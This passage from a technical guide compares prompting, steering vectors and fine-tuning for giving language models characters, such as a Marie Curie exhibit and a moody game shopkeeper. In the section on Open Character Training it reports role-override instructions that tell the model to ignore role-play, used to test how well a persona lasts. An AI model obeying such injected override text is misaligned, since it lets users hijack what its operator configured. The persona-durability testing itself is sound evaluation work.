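Steering can move an average as intended while making the responses nearly identical. Suppose an unsteered model plays a game 20 times, giving away nothing in half the runs and $30 in the other half. Its average gift is $15 and its choices have an entropy of 1 bit. If the steered model gives $55 every time, the average has risen but the entropy is 0. Sun and Zhang saw variety shrink at high steering strengths in both directions. For written answers, the experimenter can use a text-similarity measure to compare every pair of responses to the same prompt, then count repeated names, jokes and opening phrases. Comparing responses across different prompts would hide the problem, because the prompts create variety.

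Long conversations are harder to assess, and studies of side effects have mostly tested single answers and decisions. Each steered reply becomes part of the context for the next, so exaggeration could build up even at a steering strength that is safe for a single answer. The effect could instead fade if the user's practical questions pull the model back towards the assistant character.

A scripted conversation of 15 turns can test for both. The script might ask the innkeeper's name and home town near the beginning, middle and end, with requests for directions and recipes in between. The experimenter runs it with and without steering and scores each turn separately. A third run, with steering switched off after turn 8, shows how much of the character persists from the earlier text alone. If its later replies are as convincing as those in the fully steered run, steering after turn 8 adds risk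 without making the character more convincing.

### Whether the character acts as it talks

Sun and Zhang tested whether a model's words matched its choices by having Qwen2.5 7B play economic games. They extracted an altruism vector from answers to 50 moral dilemmas, applied it at layer 20, and asked the model for a decision and a brief justification. GPT-4.1-mini rated the altruism of each response and separately extracted the decision.

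In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and chooses how much to give to another player, who has no say. The average gift rose from $15 without steering to $55 at a strength of 3. Steering also changed the model's justifications. The word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per response at a strength of −3 and 0.02 times at 3, while "kind" rose from 0 to 1.1.

The model's altruism rating and its behavior didn't always change by similar amounts. In another game, the model had previously cost the other player $100 and could offer compensation. When the steering strength rose from 0 to 5, its altruism rating tripled, but the amount it offered rose by only 50%.

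Steering with a forgiveness vector sometimes made the model's language more forgiving but its behaviour less so. In the Trust Game, any money the model sends triples in value, and the other player decides how much to return. Sun and Zhang told the model that this player had kept everything last time. Steering towards forgiveness produced warm language about rebuilding confidence, which the judge rated as highly forgiving, but the model sent around $30, less than it sent without steering. The unsteered model more often sympathised with the other player's difficulties and considered what it could gain. The same reversal appeared in a game about costly punishment and another about choosing a partner.

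Kocielnik and colleagues found that vectors from descriptions of risk-takers changed questionnaire answers but not choices in games. A model steered to play a generous innkeeper should therefore face decisions, such as whether to waive the bill of a guest who has lost his purse. The experimenter should count how often it waives the bill, since a judge may respond to the innkeeper's kind speech rather than to its decisions.

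Steering away from altruism worked less well than steering towards it. The model became slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but at stronger negative values its offers increased in two of the games. Perhaps there was little altruism to remove, because unprompted responses got ratings similar to those of responses to prompts that asked for self-interest. Sun and Zhang also suggest that selfishness may lie along a different direction. Any large disturbance might also push offers towards middling amounts, which they could have checked by steering with random vectors.

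Negative steering can sometimes have a strong effect, however. When Izawa and colleagues prompted models to show a trait and then subtracted its vector, they could suppress the trait strongly, especially with the head-level method. The asymmetry between positive and negative steering may be greatest for traits that the model barely shows to begin with.

### Steering a few attention heads

Izawa and colleagues address lost coherence by steering a smaller part of the model. Each attention layer contains several heads, which process the text in parallel. The layer adds their combined output to everything already in the residual stream, so a vector extracted from the stream may include much that is unrelated to the trait, and steering amplifies that too.

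To find the relevant heads, the researchers calculated a difference of means for each head's contribution to the layer's output. They scored a head by the dot product of its vector with the vector for the whole layer:

sᵢ = cᵢ · (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

If three heads have the vectors (3, 0), (1, 2) and (0, −2), their sum is (4, 0) and their scores are 12, 4 and 0. The last two mostly cancel each other, so the first is the one to steer.

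In both models, three heads in a single layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama) had high scores for nearly every trait. Setting the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero sharply reduced the traits a prompt had asked for, but removing random heads did not. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable.

The steering test started from a prompt that discouraged the trait and compared five places to add a vector. Each method's result is the best trait score it could reach while keeping coherence at or above a set minimum, averaged over minimums from 80 to the highest level all the methods could reach.

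| Where the vector is added | Humour, Qwen | Resignation, Llama | Making up facts, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, end of layer | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream, just after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Output of the whole attention layer | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| Three selected heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
| Selected heads plus opposing heads | 41.1 | 43.3 | 25.9 |

Steering three heads therefore usually produced more of the trait at the same coherence. For humour in Qwen, it produced more than three times as much as the usual method and about twice as much as steering the stream just after attention. The gain for resignation in Llama was modest, and for made-up facts in Llama, steering the stream just after attention was clearly better. Across tests of both adding and subtracting traits, steering the three heads was best in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of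 12 on Llama.

When Izawa and colleagues added a trait, steering the heads sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores more than steering the residual stream did. Larger models may also need a longer search for influential heads, because Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had them in several layers. The tests covered only traits, so it is unclear whether steering three heads could make a model in the role of a debugger call itself Alex Carter. Head-level steering is worth trying when a residual-stream vector produces the right manner but makes the output too incoherent.

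### What a judge can miss

Most of these measurements depend on model judges, which may give caricature high scores. At a strength of 1.5, the passionate post about the bookshop scored 99 for the trait and about 85 for coherence, even though much of it was in capitals, with lines like "ARE YOU READY?!" It would pass a coherence floor of 80, but few people would want to talk to this character for long.

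Izawa and colleagues checked their judge against three people, who agreed with it on 92.8% of comparisons for trait expression and 91.7% for coherence. But each comparison paired a response that scored above 80 with one that scored between 10 and 30. The test therefore shows that the judge can tell passionate text from flat text and sense from nonsense, but not whether it can tell a lively character from a shouting one. To test that, people would have to compare responses from moderate and strong steering, without knowing which is which, and choose the more believable speaker.

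Using the same judge for extraction and evaluation can also build that judge's preferences into the vector. In the game study, GPT-4.1-mini selected the responses used for extraction and later rated the steered output. Sun and Zhang acknowledge that this may be circular. Measurements of money are less affected because the judge only has to read off a number.

A steered model makes an especially poor judge. *Persona Matters* had its models mark 4,500 answers under each of 15 steering conditions. Models steered towards malice or rudeness marked more harshly, and those steered away from malice or towards optimism marked more leniently. For gpt-oss-20b, steering away from malice raised the average mark by 0.233, and steering towards factuality lowered it by 0.101. The average shifts in the two Qwen models were no larger than 0.030, but the effect varied between questions. On an essay about censorship,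 Qwen3 4B's harshest and most lenient conditions differed by 0.338, compared with 0.021 on the cell-membrane question. Anyone who uses one copy of a model both to play a character and to score it should switch off steering before scoring.

### Uneven effects across inputs

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that vectors can backfire on some inputs. It tested two chat models that are now old, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, it measured how fast the model's preference for the wanted answer rose with steering strength. In several sets, the preference fell on almost half the questions. This was partly due to a superficial feature, the answer's label. Some vectors worked better when the wanted answer was labelled A, and others when it was labelled B, even though the extraction data contained equal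 numbers of each.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) looked for signs in the extraction data that steering would be unreliable, using 36 sets of two-choice questions and Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the differences between the positive and negative activations pointed in similar directions from one pair to the next. For example, if two pairs have the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1), the steering vector is their average, (4, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with it. The differences (4, 8) and (4, −8) produce the same vector, but it matches both of them poorly, with a cosine similarity of only 0.45.

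Braun also found that steering worked better when the positive and negative activations were well separated along the vector. Bas and Novak found no such relationship in written responses across 50 behaviours, so separation may not predict how well steering works in open conversation. The cosines are easy to compute and may reveal a bad contrast set early. After steering, the experimenter should still report the share of questions on which trait expression fell, alongside the average.

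### More than one vector can work

A vector that passes every check still needn't be the model's own representation of the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from an approximation that holds for small steps:

change in output ≈ αJv

The matrix J describes how the scores for the next token respond to small changes in the activation. If a direction u has no effect on the output, then Ju = 0, so steering with v + u produces the same output as steering with v. For example, if an activation had two components and only the first affected the output, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 2) would steer identically, although their cosine similarity is only 0.45.

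The researchers tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with five traits, including formality and politeness. For each trait, they extracted one vector by subtracting means and another by finding the main direction of variation in the same data. The cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores they produced differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. Braun similarly found that seven styles of extraction prompt gave clearly different vectors that performed about equally well.

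Another of Venkatesh and Kurapath's tests is less convincing. They added random perpendicular vectors to v and found little change in the trait scores. But when the added vector was as long as v, it changed Qwen's next-token scores about as much as steering did (40.9 compared with 43.7 for formality), so it was not inert. They point out that replacing v with a random vector changed these scores even more. This is expected, because replacing v with a perpendicular vector of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding that vector to v. Even if no directions are inert, the ratio of the change from adding to the change from replacing should therefore be about 1/√2, or 0.71. Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which fits Venkatesh and Kurapath's explanation better.

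Steering vectors that produce equal amounts of sarcasm may differ in how much they harm the accuracy or variety of the model's responses, so it makes sense to extract several from different contrast prompts and keep the one that does the least damage.

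## Choosing between prompting, steering and fine-tuning

A prompt is the natural place to start for any character, because it takes minutes to write and works with any model that accepts text. In direct comparisons, a good prompt usually brings out the wanted behaviour more fully than a fixed vector does. The strength of a vector is easier to adjust, and fine-tuning makes it harder for users to get the model to drop the character. Experimenters who need more than one of these advantages can combine the methods.

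### Prompts against fixed vectors

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on lists of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, using the tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each method had to bring the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. For the prompting condition, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the instruction. A model judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept (c), for relevance to the instruction (r) and for fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

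score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

The score is 0 if any of the three is 0, so it heavily penalises steering that damages the text. An answer with 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5, while a fluent answer about the bridge that ignores the question gets 0.

Prompting averaged 0.894. The fine-tuning methods averaged between 0.615 and 0.741. LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, scored the lowest of these. Steering with a difference of means averaged 0.239. Prompting worked much better on the larger model than on the smaller one, but steering did not.

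When Wu and colleagues used the vectors to detect whether a passage contained a concept, no other method did significantly better, so the vectors hadn't simply missed the concepts. The contrast data may be part of the problem. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones in response to different instructions, so each vector also contained the difference between the two models' writing. The persona-vector procedure avoids this by having one model answer the same questions for both sets of examples. Many of the concepts also concerned particular words or topics, so the benchmark is weaker evidence about characters. In other studies, vectors have roughly matched prompts for personality traits.

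Wu and colleagues also steered with features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations into many directions, with only a few active at a time. These features scored 0.165 on average. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this result understates how well the features can steer. When they selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, steering improved greatly and came close to the LoRA score, but it still scored below prompting.

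### What a prompt does inside the model

To find out why prompts do better, *Steer Like the LLM* (May 2026) treats a prompt as a form of steering and measures the steps it takes. The researchers had a model answer with a prompt that asked for a trait. They then ran the same answer through the model without that prompt and subtracted the activations:

dᵢ = hᵢ(with prompt) − hᵢ(without prompt)

The difference dᵢ is the step that the prompt added at token i. With a prompt for flattery, the steps in Llama 3.2 3B were large at some tokens and almost zero at others. A fixed vector adds the same step at every token. Suppose the sarcastic innkeeper says, "Certainly, your majesty, second door on the left." A prompt might change the activations a lot just before "your majesty" and very little during "second door on the left." A fixed vector strong enough to produce the joke would change them equally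 at both points, and might garble the directions to the door.

The researchers then trained a form of steering to imitate the prompt:

h' = h + α · max(0, h · w + b) · z

Here z is the direction, and w and b determine how far to move the current activation along it. If h · w + b is 3 at one token and −1 at another, the activation moves by 3αz at the first token and does not move at the second. Training adjusts z, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to those the prompt produces. Before training, a judge removed answers that were incoherent or lacked the trait, so training used only answers where the prompt had worked.

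The table compares methods on malice, flattery and making up facts. For each method, the researchers estimated the average trait score, out of 100, at the steering strength where its answers were as coherent as those from prompting.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, fixed strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
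| Trained vector, varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, fixed strength, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, varying strength, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The ordinary persona vector reached only a third to a half of the prompt's score at equal coherence. Varying the vector's strength helped a lot when the researchers steered one layer. It made little difference when they steered every layer, and even vectors of fixed strength then did about as well as the prompt. Differences in strength therefore explain only part of the gap. A prompt also acts at every layer, and training finds better directions than subtraction does.

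The same approach reversed the AxBench result. These scores are for the concepts AxBench took from layer 20 of each model. The prompt and both sets of trained vectors act on every layer.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Trained vectors, fixed strength, every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Trained vectors, varying strength, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |

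HyperSteer, a 2025 method, uses a second network to compute the intervention from the user's prompt and a steering instruction. It had already scored slightly higher than prompting, with 0.742 and 1.091. Steering can therefore beat a prompt, but simple subtraction still does much worse. The new method's lead over prompting came from expressing the concept more strongly, and on the smaller model its answers became noticeably less relevant. It also requires a training run, which reduces the computation that steering saves compared with fine-tuning.

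Prompting also did better than steering in a test of formatting instructions on Gemma 2 9B. The model followed 85.7% of the instructions with a prompt and 71.9% with the best steering method. Five of the twelve types of instruction needed a detail such as the number of sections to write. A vector for "use sections" can be made stronger or weaker, but it can't specify three sections. Similarly, a vector for "shopkeeper" can't supply a price list.

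### A persona prompt and a quickly made vector

In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) tried to make models answer a moral questionnaire as Norwegians do. The questionnaire has 30 scored items on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and 1,282 people in Norway had already answered it. Three of the six open models tested passed an attention check based on two extra items. The other three gave nearly the same answer to every item, and their average scores resembled the human ones because those answers were near the middle of the scale.

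The researchers measured how far a model's five scores were from the human averages with the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x contains the model's scores, μ contains the human averages, and Σ describes how people's scores vary and correlate. With only one score, d² would be the square of the number of standard deviations between the model and the human average, so a model 2 standard deviations away would have a d² of 4.

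A short prompt described the respondent as an adult in a Nordic welfare state with moderate moral views typical of Norwegians. It included no survey results, but it reduced d² by 44% in Gemma 4 E4B, 62% in Qwen3 14B and 77% in Qwen3 8B. It also raised Qwen3 8B's probability of passing the attention check from about 30% to 98% when the answer scale was reversed.

Andersen and Dichas steered models using activation addition at layer 15. In both Qwen models, a vector for loyalty over betrayal made the questionnaire's five scores nearly equal. In Gemma, it raised the loyalty score by 5.7 points but the authority score by 8.4. By contrast, prompts for the two broad moral outlooks in the theory behind the questionnaire reliably moved the scores in the expected directions.

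One steered run did bring Gemma closer to the Norwegians. Subtracting the loyalty vector reduced d² from 5.42 to 1.87, mainly by lowering very high scores for care and fairness. The vector was meant to change loyalty, so this improvement was probably accidental.

The comparison puts steering at a disadvantage. None of the vectors targeted Norwegians, each came from a single pair of sentences, and the researchers chose the steering strength using a model that had failed the attention check. Averaging over many responses and running a proper sweep might have produced much better vectors. The prompt needed neither step, which is a practical advantage.

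### Training the character into the weights

Fine-tuning requires the most preparation. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant ones. They began each persona with about ten statements in the first person, such as a willingness to tease the user gently. The training then had two stages:

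1. **Preference training.** A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts while following the statements. The model to be trained answered the same prompts without them. Training made the larger model's answers more likely and the other answers less likely.
2. **Training on the model's own reflections.** The partly trained model wrote 10,000 texts about itself, such as biographies and letters, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then trained it further on this material.

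To test how well a persona lasted, the researchers took 500 prompts and added instructions to drop the role. One instruction told the model to ignore any role-play and respond in a way that felt true to its real identity. They checked whether a separate classifier, which they had trained to recognise the 11 personas from ordinary answers, could still identify them.

Personas set by a prompt broke easily, and the models often returned to the generic assistant. Steered personas held up much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Trained personas held up best on average. A likely reason prompted personas broke easily is that the system prompt and an instruction to drop the role are both text, so the newer instruction can override the older one. A user's message can't remove a steering vector or change the weights, although it can still influence the answer.

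Training on the reflections made the persona more durable and helped the model recover it when a conversation had started without it. In another test, the original model gave the first answer as an ordinary assistant, and a trained model had to continue when the user said "Tell me more". The classifier's score, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.66 to 0.84 after preference training alone and 0.86 to 0.95 after both stages.

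A judge also compared the coherence of answers from different methods. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model.

| Trained model compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |

The 56.5% is close to a tie, since its standard error is 6.2 points. Maiya and colleagues found that Gemma exaggerated less than the other models when prompted. Steering sometimes produced wild exaggeration. When asked about vaccines, the steered sarcastic Llama wrote a rant in capitals with a very long hyphenated insult, while the trained one congratulated the user on their internet research. The researchers found steering strength hard to tune, so a more careful sweep of strengths might have narrowed the gap.

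The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, the same model that wrote the preferred answers for training. It may have scored the trained models higher because their answers resembled its own, and the study had no human raters to check this. The classifier test avoids this problem, but it measures only whether the style is recognisable.

The bigger limitation for non-assistant characters is that the researchers described all 11 personas as assistants. In its sarcastic answer about vaccines, the trained Llama still called itself a language model. The study therefore shows that training can give an assistant a lasting manner. An experimenter could start the list with "I keep a roadside inn" instead, but Maiya and colleagues didn't test whether the model would then maintain a human identity under pressure.

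Training also had side effects, so a trained character needs the same checks as a steered one. The researchers ran five benchmarks on three of the personas. The two benign personas, focused on human flourishing and on love for living things, changed most scores by a few points. But on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, Qwen's score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with one and 47.4 with the other. These drops are several times the standard error of about 1.2, although Qwen's average over the five benchmarks rose.

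### Whether a trained trait spreads

A developer might train a shopkeeper only on conversations about buying and selling, then find that players ask about dragons. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied how far a trained trait extends beyond the topics in its training data. They trained five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to give unsafe advice or excessive flattery in one area, then measured the same behaviour in others. The rates were related by a simple formula:

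Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, a trait that appears in 84% of answers on the training topic would appear in 50% of answers on the new one, and a trait that appears in 50% on the training topic would appear in about 31% on the new one.

Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the size of the LoRA matrices mostly moved a model along the same line, so gentler training reduced the trait in both areas. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave a flatter line than training only the first three, with a slope b of 0.37 instead of 0.63 from medical questions to home repairs. Steering at different depths showed no such pattern, so results about where to steer may be a poor guide to where to train.

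Flattery spread almost completely, with nearly equal rates in trained and untrained areas, whichever layers the researchers updated. A moody tone may behave more like flattery than like bad medical advice, since it can appear in an answer on any subject. This is a guess based on two traits, neither of which was a whole character, so a developer should still test the character on subjects outside its training, such as by asking the shopkeeper about dragons.

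### Combining the methods

The simplest combination is a prompt and a vector. In *Steer Like the LLM*'s formatting test, adding the varying-strength vector at one layer raised the share of instructions followed from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma 2 9B, with almost no loss of coherence. On Mistral 7B, the share rose from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5. The gain was largest where the prompt alone worked poorly. The user vector for simulated customers likewise helped mainly where the prompt left something unspecified.

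A steering vector can also help train a model that no longer needs it. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with vector-steered policy optimisation, which addresses a common problem in reinforcement learning. Training can only reward behaviour that the model already shows sometimes, so if a model almost never writes like an expert, a reward for expert writing has little effect.

To get more varied answers, Zhang and colleagues had the model answer each question at several strengths, for example −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. The reward was

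reward = correctness + k × strength

where k sets the importance of style. With k = 1, a correct answer gets 1.3 at strength 0.3 and 0.7 at −0.3, while a wrong answer at 0.3 gets only 0.3. Training then makes the unsteered model more likely to write the answers with above-average rewards.

On a broad test of academic knowledge, training with steering and a reward for expert writing raised Qwen3 4B's score for expert explanation from 26.3 to 64.3. The same reward without steering reached 30.6, and training on another model's expert rewrites reached 45.0. On mathematics problems, the gap was smaller, with 46.1 for the steered training and 43.1 for the rewrites. Accuracy on the knowledge test rose from 44.0% to 75.4% with steering and to 63.5% without it, so most of the gain came from practising the task.

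The style reward depends on the strength of the steering, so the vector has to work as intended. If a vector for moodiness also made the shopkeeper greedy, training could build in the greed. Playing a character also has no correct answer to reward, so the experimenter would need another main reward, such as a judge's score for coherence. The method is worth considering when steering produces a convincing manner and the finished model has to run on software that can't steer. The published targets were styles of explanation and reasoning, and included no fictional characters.

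A vector can also guide the search for a prompt. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) started with random strings of eight tokens and repeatedly replaced tokens to move the activation away from an unwanted trait, with a penalty for improbable text. The search requires access to the model's weights, but anyone can use the finished prompt with that model.

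Across three traits and three models, unwanted answers averaged 62.4% with no intervention, 56.1% with a steering vector, 55.5% with a handwritten prompt, 47.4% with prompts that GPT-4o had repeatedly rewritten, and 45.8% with prompts from the search. These averages are only a rough guide because the target for flattery was 50%, meaning the model would agree and disagree equally often.

Many of the strings the search found make no sense to a reader. One that reduced flattery in Llama was "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,". Some strings may also have exploited the test. The flattering answer was often labelled "(A)", and some strings contained the letter "b", which could push the model towards the other label without making it less inclined to flatter. Saini and colleagues only tried to suppress traits, and they tested this with multiple-choice questions. To bring out a character,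 it is easier to ask a strong model to rewrite the prompt, which also gives a prompt that a person can edit.

### A decision table

| Need | Prompting | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Any model that accepts text | A model whose activations the user can change | Open weights, or a developer's fine-tuning service |
| Facts about the character | Strong, because the facts can go in the prompt | Weak without a prompt | Possible with suitable examples, but harder to correct |
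| Gradual control | Rough steps, through wording | Fine steps, through α | Usually a separate training run for each level |
| Durability under pressure | Weak in Maiya and colleagues' tests | Good on Llama and Gemma, poor on Qwen | Best on average |
| Many characters | One description each | One vector each, but new traits need a sweep | One training run and set of add-on weights each |
| Cost | Minutes to write, plus extra text to process in each request | About 10 hours on one processor for a full sweep of one trait | Thousands of examples and a training run |

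When all three methods are available, it makes sense to write the best prompt first and record how it fails. If the model gets facts wrong, the prompt needs more information. If the character's manner is too weak, or needs to change during a conversation, a steering vector is worth trying. Fine-tuning is worthwhile when users keep getting the model to drop the character and the developer expects to use the character long enough to justify the work.

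The number of characters affects storage as well as labour. If a layer's activations have 4,096 numbers, so does a steering vector for that layer. A LoRA update of rank 64, the size Maiya and colleagues used, needs 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 numbers for one square matrix of that width, and a model has many. Storing two hundred sets of add-on weights is still feasible, but running and checking two hundred training runs is a lot of work.

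### A historical figure

Suppose a museum wants a language model to play Marie Curie for its visitors. They will ask about radium, her Nobel prizes and her life in Paris, so accuracy matters most. Steering did much worse than prompting for Curie in Bas and Novak's tests, so a steering vector alone is a poor choice.

The museum should start with a prompt that contains a short biography of Curie and describes how she speaks. For each question, a program can add relevant passages from letters and reliable histories. The prompt should also state that her knowledge ends in 1934, when she died, so that the character doesn't claim to remember later events such as the moon landing. None of this requires access to activations, so the museum can choose a large closed model if that follows the prompt best.

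A set of 60 test questions could include 20 with documented answers, 20 about later events, and 20 that the sources don't cover. The last group is important because a fluent answer can contain an invented private opinion that visitors mistake for history. If the answers are accurate but still sound like an assistant, the next step is to add a few examples of her own writing to the prompt.

A steering vector might help if the museum runs an open model and wants Curie to have a more reserved manner. The contrast data should pair a reserved scientist with an expansive one, so that the vector doesn't capture Curie's fame or profession. The museum would then repeat all 60 questions at each steering strength, because steering can lower accuracy even when it targets manner. Fine-tuning on her letters could make the voice more durable, but the biography should stay in the prompt, where a curator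 can correct it in a minute.

If a visitor sincerely asks whether this is really Curie, the model should step out of the role and say that it is an AI. The prompt can specify when to do this, and the museum should test that question alongside attempts to disrupt the exhibit.

### A moody shopkeeper

A shopkeeper in a game has few facts to remember, and the game can supply them in the prompt. His mood has to change as players haggle, break things and apologise. Steering is a good way to make those changes if the studio runs an open model on its own servers.

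The studio should first try three prompts, one each for a calm, an irritable and a furious shopkeeper. That may be enough for a minor character. If the changes between moods are too abrupt, the studio can extract a vector from his irritable and calm answers, and keep his name, stock and prices in the prompt.

The game then needs to convert a mood into a steering strength. Nervousness in *PERSONA* didn't rise evenly with α, and irritability may not either. The studio should therefore score it at several strengths, as in these invented results:

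| Strength, as a fraction of the activation norm | Irritability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 95 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 95 |
| 0.10 | 60 | 93 |
| 0.15 | 85 | 88 |
| 0.20 | 92 | 70 |

If the lowest acceptable coherence is 85, the game can use strengths up to 0.15. To reach an irritability of 40 after some haggling, it can interpolate between the second and third rows:

0.05 + 0.05 × (40 − 15) / (60 − 15) ≈ 0.078

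When the player apologises, the game can lower the target to 15 and the strength to 0.05. The shopkeeper may take a reply or two to calm down, because his angry lines are still in the conversation. That could suit the scene. If he stays angry too long, the game can replace those lines with a neutral summary.

The studio also has to decide what the shopkeeper's mood can affect. Steering can change how a character talks without changing what it chooses, so the game's code should set prices and discounts. The model can then explain a price rudely without accidentally giving too large a discount.

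Players will tell the shopkeeper to drop the role, so the studio should test such messages at every mood setting. With the vector applied, he may stay in the same mood while admitting to being an AI, because the trait and the identity are separate. If that happens often and the game has only one important shopkeeper, fine-tuning a model to play him is reasonable. The vector can still adjust his mood if the studio extracts it again from the fine-tuned model. For two hundred minor shopkeepers, writing a description for each and sharing one irritability vector would take far less work than fine-tuning.
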